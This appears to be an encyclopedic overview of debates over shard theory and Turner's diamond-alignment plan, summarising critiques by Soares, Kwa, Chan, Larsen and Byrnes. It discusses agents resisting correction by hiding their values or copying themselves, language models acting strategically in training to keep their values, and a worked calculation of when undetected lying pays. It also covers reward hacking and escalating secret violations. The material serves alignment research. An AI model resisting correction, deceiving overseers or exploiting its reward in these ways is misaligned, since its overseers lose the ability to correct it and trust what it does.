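In a reply published in October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that training centred on diamonds would make an agent intelligent. Soares argued that if the designers added tasks that require thought, the rewards would also strengthen goals related to thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that chess and difficult mazes do require thought, and that reward training could combine imitated skills more effectively than the human experts did, but agreed that the agent would acquire other goals along the way.

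Soares also expected the agent to learn goals close to the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things or for stones cut in a certain style. It might want to be near diamonds and not care whether more of them exist. Turner asked why the agent would learn these goals instead of, rather than alongside, a desire for diamonds, but named this as one of the main ways the plan could fail. The contrasting scenes address glitter, but they don't separate being near a diamond from there being more diamonds, because the agent always earns its reward close to one. The designers would have to add tasks in which the agent makes or secures diamonds it will never see.

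Another objection is that an agent may change its values when it reflects on them. Many human values operate only in some situations. A person who couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one at a time might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this could decide to care about people they can't see, or could decide that their reluctance to kill at close range was a mistake. The more noticeable feeling doesn't always win. A person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may end up siding with the unease. Soares saw no reason to expect that an agent with many goals would settle on diamonds. Turner called this worry legitimate, but replied that an agent with a strong desire for diamonds would reject any new set of values that led to no diamonds, and that a goal is mainly at risk when it directly conflicts with other powerful goals.

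Soares also objected that Turner had solved the wrong problem. MIRI had posed the diamond problem to test whether anyone knew how to give an AI a chosen goal, so the AI had to pursue diamonds above all else. An AI that made some diamonds among other things would teach researchers little. Turner had never claimed to solve that version and thought MIRI had chosen it badly. He compared his plan to advising people to use deep learning for computer vision, which was useful advice even though nobody who followed it could write down what the trained network would compute.

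### Kwa's list and Chan's doubt

In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Kwa (2022) set out a more general plan and, with Udell, listed the conditions it would need to work. Researchers would first measure how reward schedules affect behaviour in present-day agents, then use what they learned to make a powerful model corrigible, or open to correction. Finally, they would scale the model up to superintelligence and let its tendencies settle into stable values.

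The list has 19 requirements. For example, the relation between rewards and behaviour must not be hopelessly complicated, it must hold for other training settings and stronger models, and researchers must have good enough tools for looking inside a model to tell whether it is corrigible or only pretending to be. If each requirement independently had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all 19 would be about 14%. The requirements are related, so the true figure could be much higher, but with this many requirements, a good argument for each one is not enough to support the plan.

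Kwa also describes several ways in which a good shard could lose its influence:

- It responds to certain observations, and these no longer occur once the agent is in a new kind of situation.
- It has a goal but doesn't protect that goal from being changed.
- Training limits how capable the corrigible shards become, while the others keep improving.

Even if the schedule instills the intended values, the agent may become useless. Suppose one part of the agent searches for effective plans and another rejects any plan that works against people. As the search becomes more powerful, a smaller and smaller share of its plans may pass.

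Kwa thinks the human example helps least with the last step of the plan, in which tendencies become stable values. Kwa came to care about animals partly because doing so had high status in Kwa's culture, partly through an abstract comparison with human suffering, and partly by spending a month as a vegan to gain moral clarity. This doesn't look much like a bargain between competing shards. In a comment below the post, Turner replied that the usual approach, which is to find a perfect objective and then get an agent to adopt it, is even harder. Turner thinks both steps go against the way minds form. Kwa agreed that this would be reasonable if Turner was right about the usual approach.

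Chan thought that a suitable schedule exists but would be hard to find. In addition to random seeds, Chan worried that an agent's values might change unpredictably if its abilities rose quickly. Chan also pointed out that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Without these, a designer has trouble checking halfway through training whether the schedule is working as intended.

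### Whether values survive reflection

The outcome of reflection can depend on how the agent resolves its conflicts. For example, an agent might want to play games with a strength of 5, but only in the 10% of situations where a game is available, and want diamonds with a strength of 1 in every situation. If it resolves the conflict while looking at a game, the desire for games is stronger by 5 to 1, but if it averages over all situations, the desire for diamonds is stronger by 1 to 0.5. Turner's plan is to make the desire for diamonds both strong and active nearly everywhere, so that it is the stronger desire in either case. But the agent also learns how to resolve conflicts during training, and nothing in the schedule is designed to control that.

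A schedule is harder to design in advance if the agent's ability rises sharply. Kwa's list requires that the agent's values settle in predictable ways, such as bargaining between shards, before it begins philosophical reflection that people can't foresee. Human development is weak evidence that values would survive a sharp rise in ability. Shard theorists can point out that people usually keep caring about their friends as they grow up and learn more, but human ability rises slowly and within narrow limits, unlike that of an agent that goes from playing chess to redesigning itself.

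### An agent that guards its values

Shard theorists expect a capable agent to protect its values. Udell gives the example of a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there. Most people avoid heroin, even though they know how rewarding it would be, because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, summarises the argument with an agent that wants paperclips and would get fewer of them if it removed that desire. As a counterexample, Larsen notes that many philosophically inclined teenagers go through a nihilist phase, though it usually ends quickly.

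The inequality behind Turner's plan holds for any values, so an agent that had learned to want shiny stones would resist correction for the same reason as one that wanted diamonds. Whether self-protection helps the designer therefore depends on which values the agent has when it becomes able to protect them. To do so, the agent must be able to predict how an update would change it, choose its actions by their expected results, and have some control over its training. Designers can still correct a mistake until the agent meets all three conditions. After that, it may hide its values or copy itself elsewhere.

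Turner accepts this and would give the important rewards early. Critics object that designers would then have only one chance to get the goal right, and couldn't confirm they had succeeded before that chance passed. Some language models have behaved strategically during training to keep their existing values, but many others have not.

A corrigible agent would be an alternative, since it would let people change its values. But corrigibility is itself a value that the agent would have to keep as it became more capable. Corrigibility also conflicts with the diamond plan, in which the agent preserves its goal by refusing to be changed.

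### Byrnes on which rewards could work

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, agrees with shard theorists that genes can directly specify little more than rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. But in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes finds shard theory an unsatisfying explanation of why people aren't ruthless, and attributes much of this lack of ruthlessness to an unusual feature of human reward.

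Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. A designer wants the first, but the two are the same in practice, because the reward function can only react to lies that someone detects. Suppose that a successful lie earns $g$, a detected lie costs $c$, and the chance of detection is $p$. Lying then pays on average whenever

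$$(1-p)\,g - p\,c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+c}.$$

If an undetected lie earns the agent 1 and a detected lie loses it 9, lying raises its expected reward when the designers catch fewer than 10% of lies. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. The agent can still gain by lying more carefully, and it learns from each success that careful lying is good.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that all such rewards eventually lead to a scheming AI. Human rewards also respond to thoughts. People feel a little pride when they imagine their friends approving of them, even when alone, and Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day.

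Byrnes uses a spider to explain the mechanism. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a person's knowledge that a spider is hiding nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. In Byrnes's account, the brain also learns to predict such reactions, and these predictions feed back into the reward system, so believing that a spider is near produces a penalty. Similarly, the belief that a distant friend is suffering can hurt, which gives a person a reason to care about friends they can't see. An artificial agent with this mechanism would need a reward function that reads some of its network's internal activity.

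Byrnes also describes a being that offers a person a series of secret deals. The first would put a speck of dust in an alien's eye and protect 100,000 people from HIV. Later deals get worse, until one would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea. The person accepts the first and refuses the last. An AI trained on visible behaviour might instead go from small undetected violations to large ones, because each had led to reward. Byrnes argues that even secret deals have consequences for the person, whose rewards depend on thoughts as well as on what others can see.

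A schedule can also fail because it trains the agent too much or too little. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) argues that continued training fits an agent's motives to the reward function too closely, so that the agent learns to exploit errors in the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to obtain it. Stopping the updates early could prevent this, but the agent's motives would then depend on the path of its training and might not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes thinks switching off all learning at a fixed time would be too crude, but he has no complete solution. Turner's plan risks stopping too early, because its agent stops its own updates once it can.

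Byrnes also uses addictive drugs as an example, but draws a different lesson than Udell does. Some people with addictions take medicines that make alcohol unpleasant or block the effects of opioids, so that their rewards agree with their values. This is wise from the person's point of view, but whoever designed the reward would see an agent that pursued a goal the reward did not support and then altered the reward to match.

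These arguments mostly concern future agents that learn largely from reward, which Byrnes considers much harder to align than today's language models. A commenter replied that language models face many of the same problems, because their rewards often come from another model's reading of a document about good conduct. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a team that has built a powerful but ruthless AI and asks what reward function to give it. Byrnes describes this as the open question, and nobody yet has a reward function that Byrnes would recommend.

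### What would change minds

Udell said shard theory should be able to predict an agent's values from its rewards before anyone tests the agent, but admitted that it would probably fail. Udell also thought that human behaviour the theory couldn't explain might prove it wrong. For example, people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, even though the reward circuits that assign credit shouldn't improve. Chan asked for experiments on small networks, including attempts to find shards inside the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The maze experiments meet part of Udell's requirement, for agents that choose between coloured shapes.

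Commenting as TurnTrout, Turner invited readers to point out a known, fatal flaw in the diamond plan. Turner thought that if nobody could, researchers had been too quick to assume that simple rewards were hopeless. Before engaging with shard theorists, Soares wanted them to list what must be true for their approach to work and to have a plan for the difficulties. Kwa's list was a first attempt at this. Another critic asked how anyone could know beforehand that most training choices would turn out well, even if that were true.

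Byrnes thinks useful evidence would include detailed maps of the brain's wiring and other data on how human social drives work. A proof that no reward function could make an AI care about people would also be useful.

Researchers could test the early part of Turner's plan with current methods. They could train an agent on the contrasting scenes, then check whether it prefers diamonds to good imitations and whether it would secure a diamond it will never see. To test the later part, they would need an agent that understands and can influence its training, and such an agent might change its behaviour because of the test.
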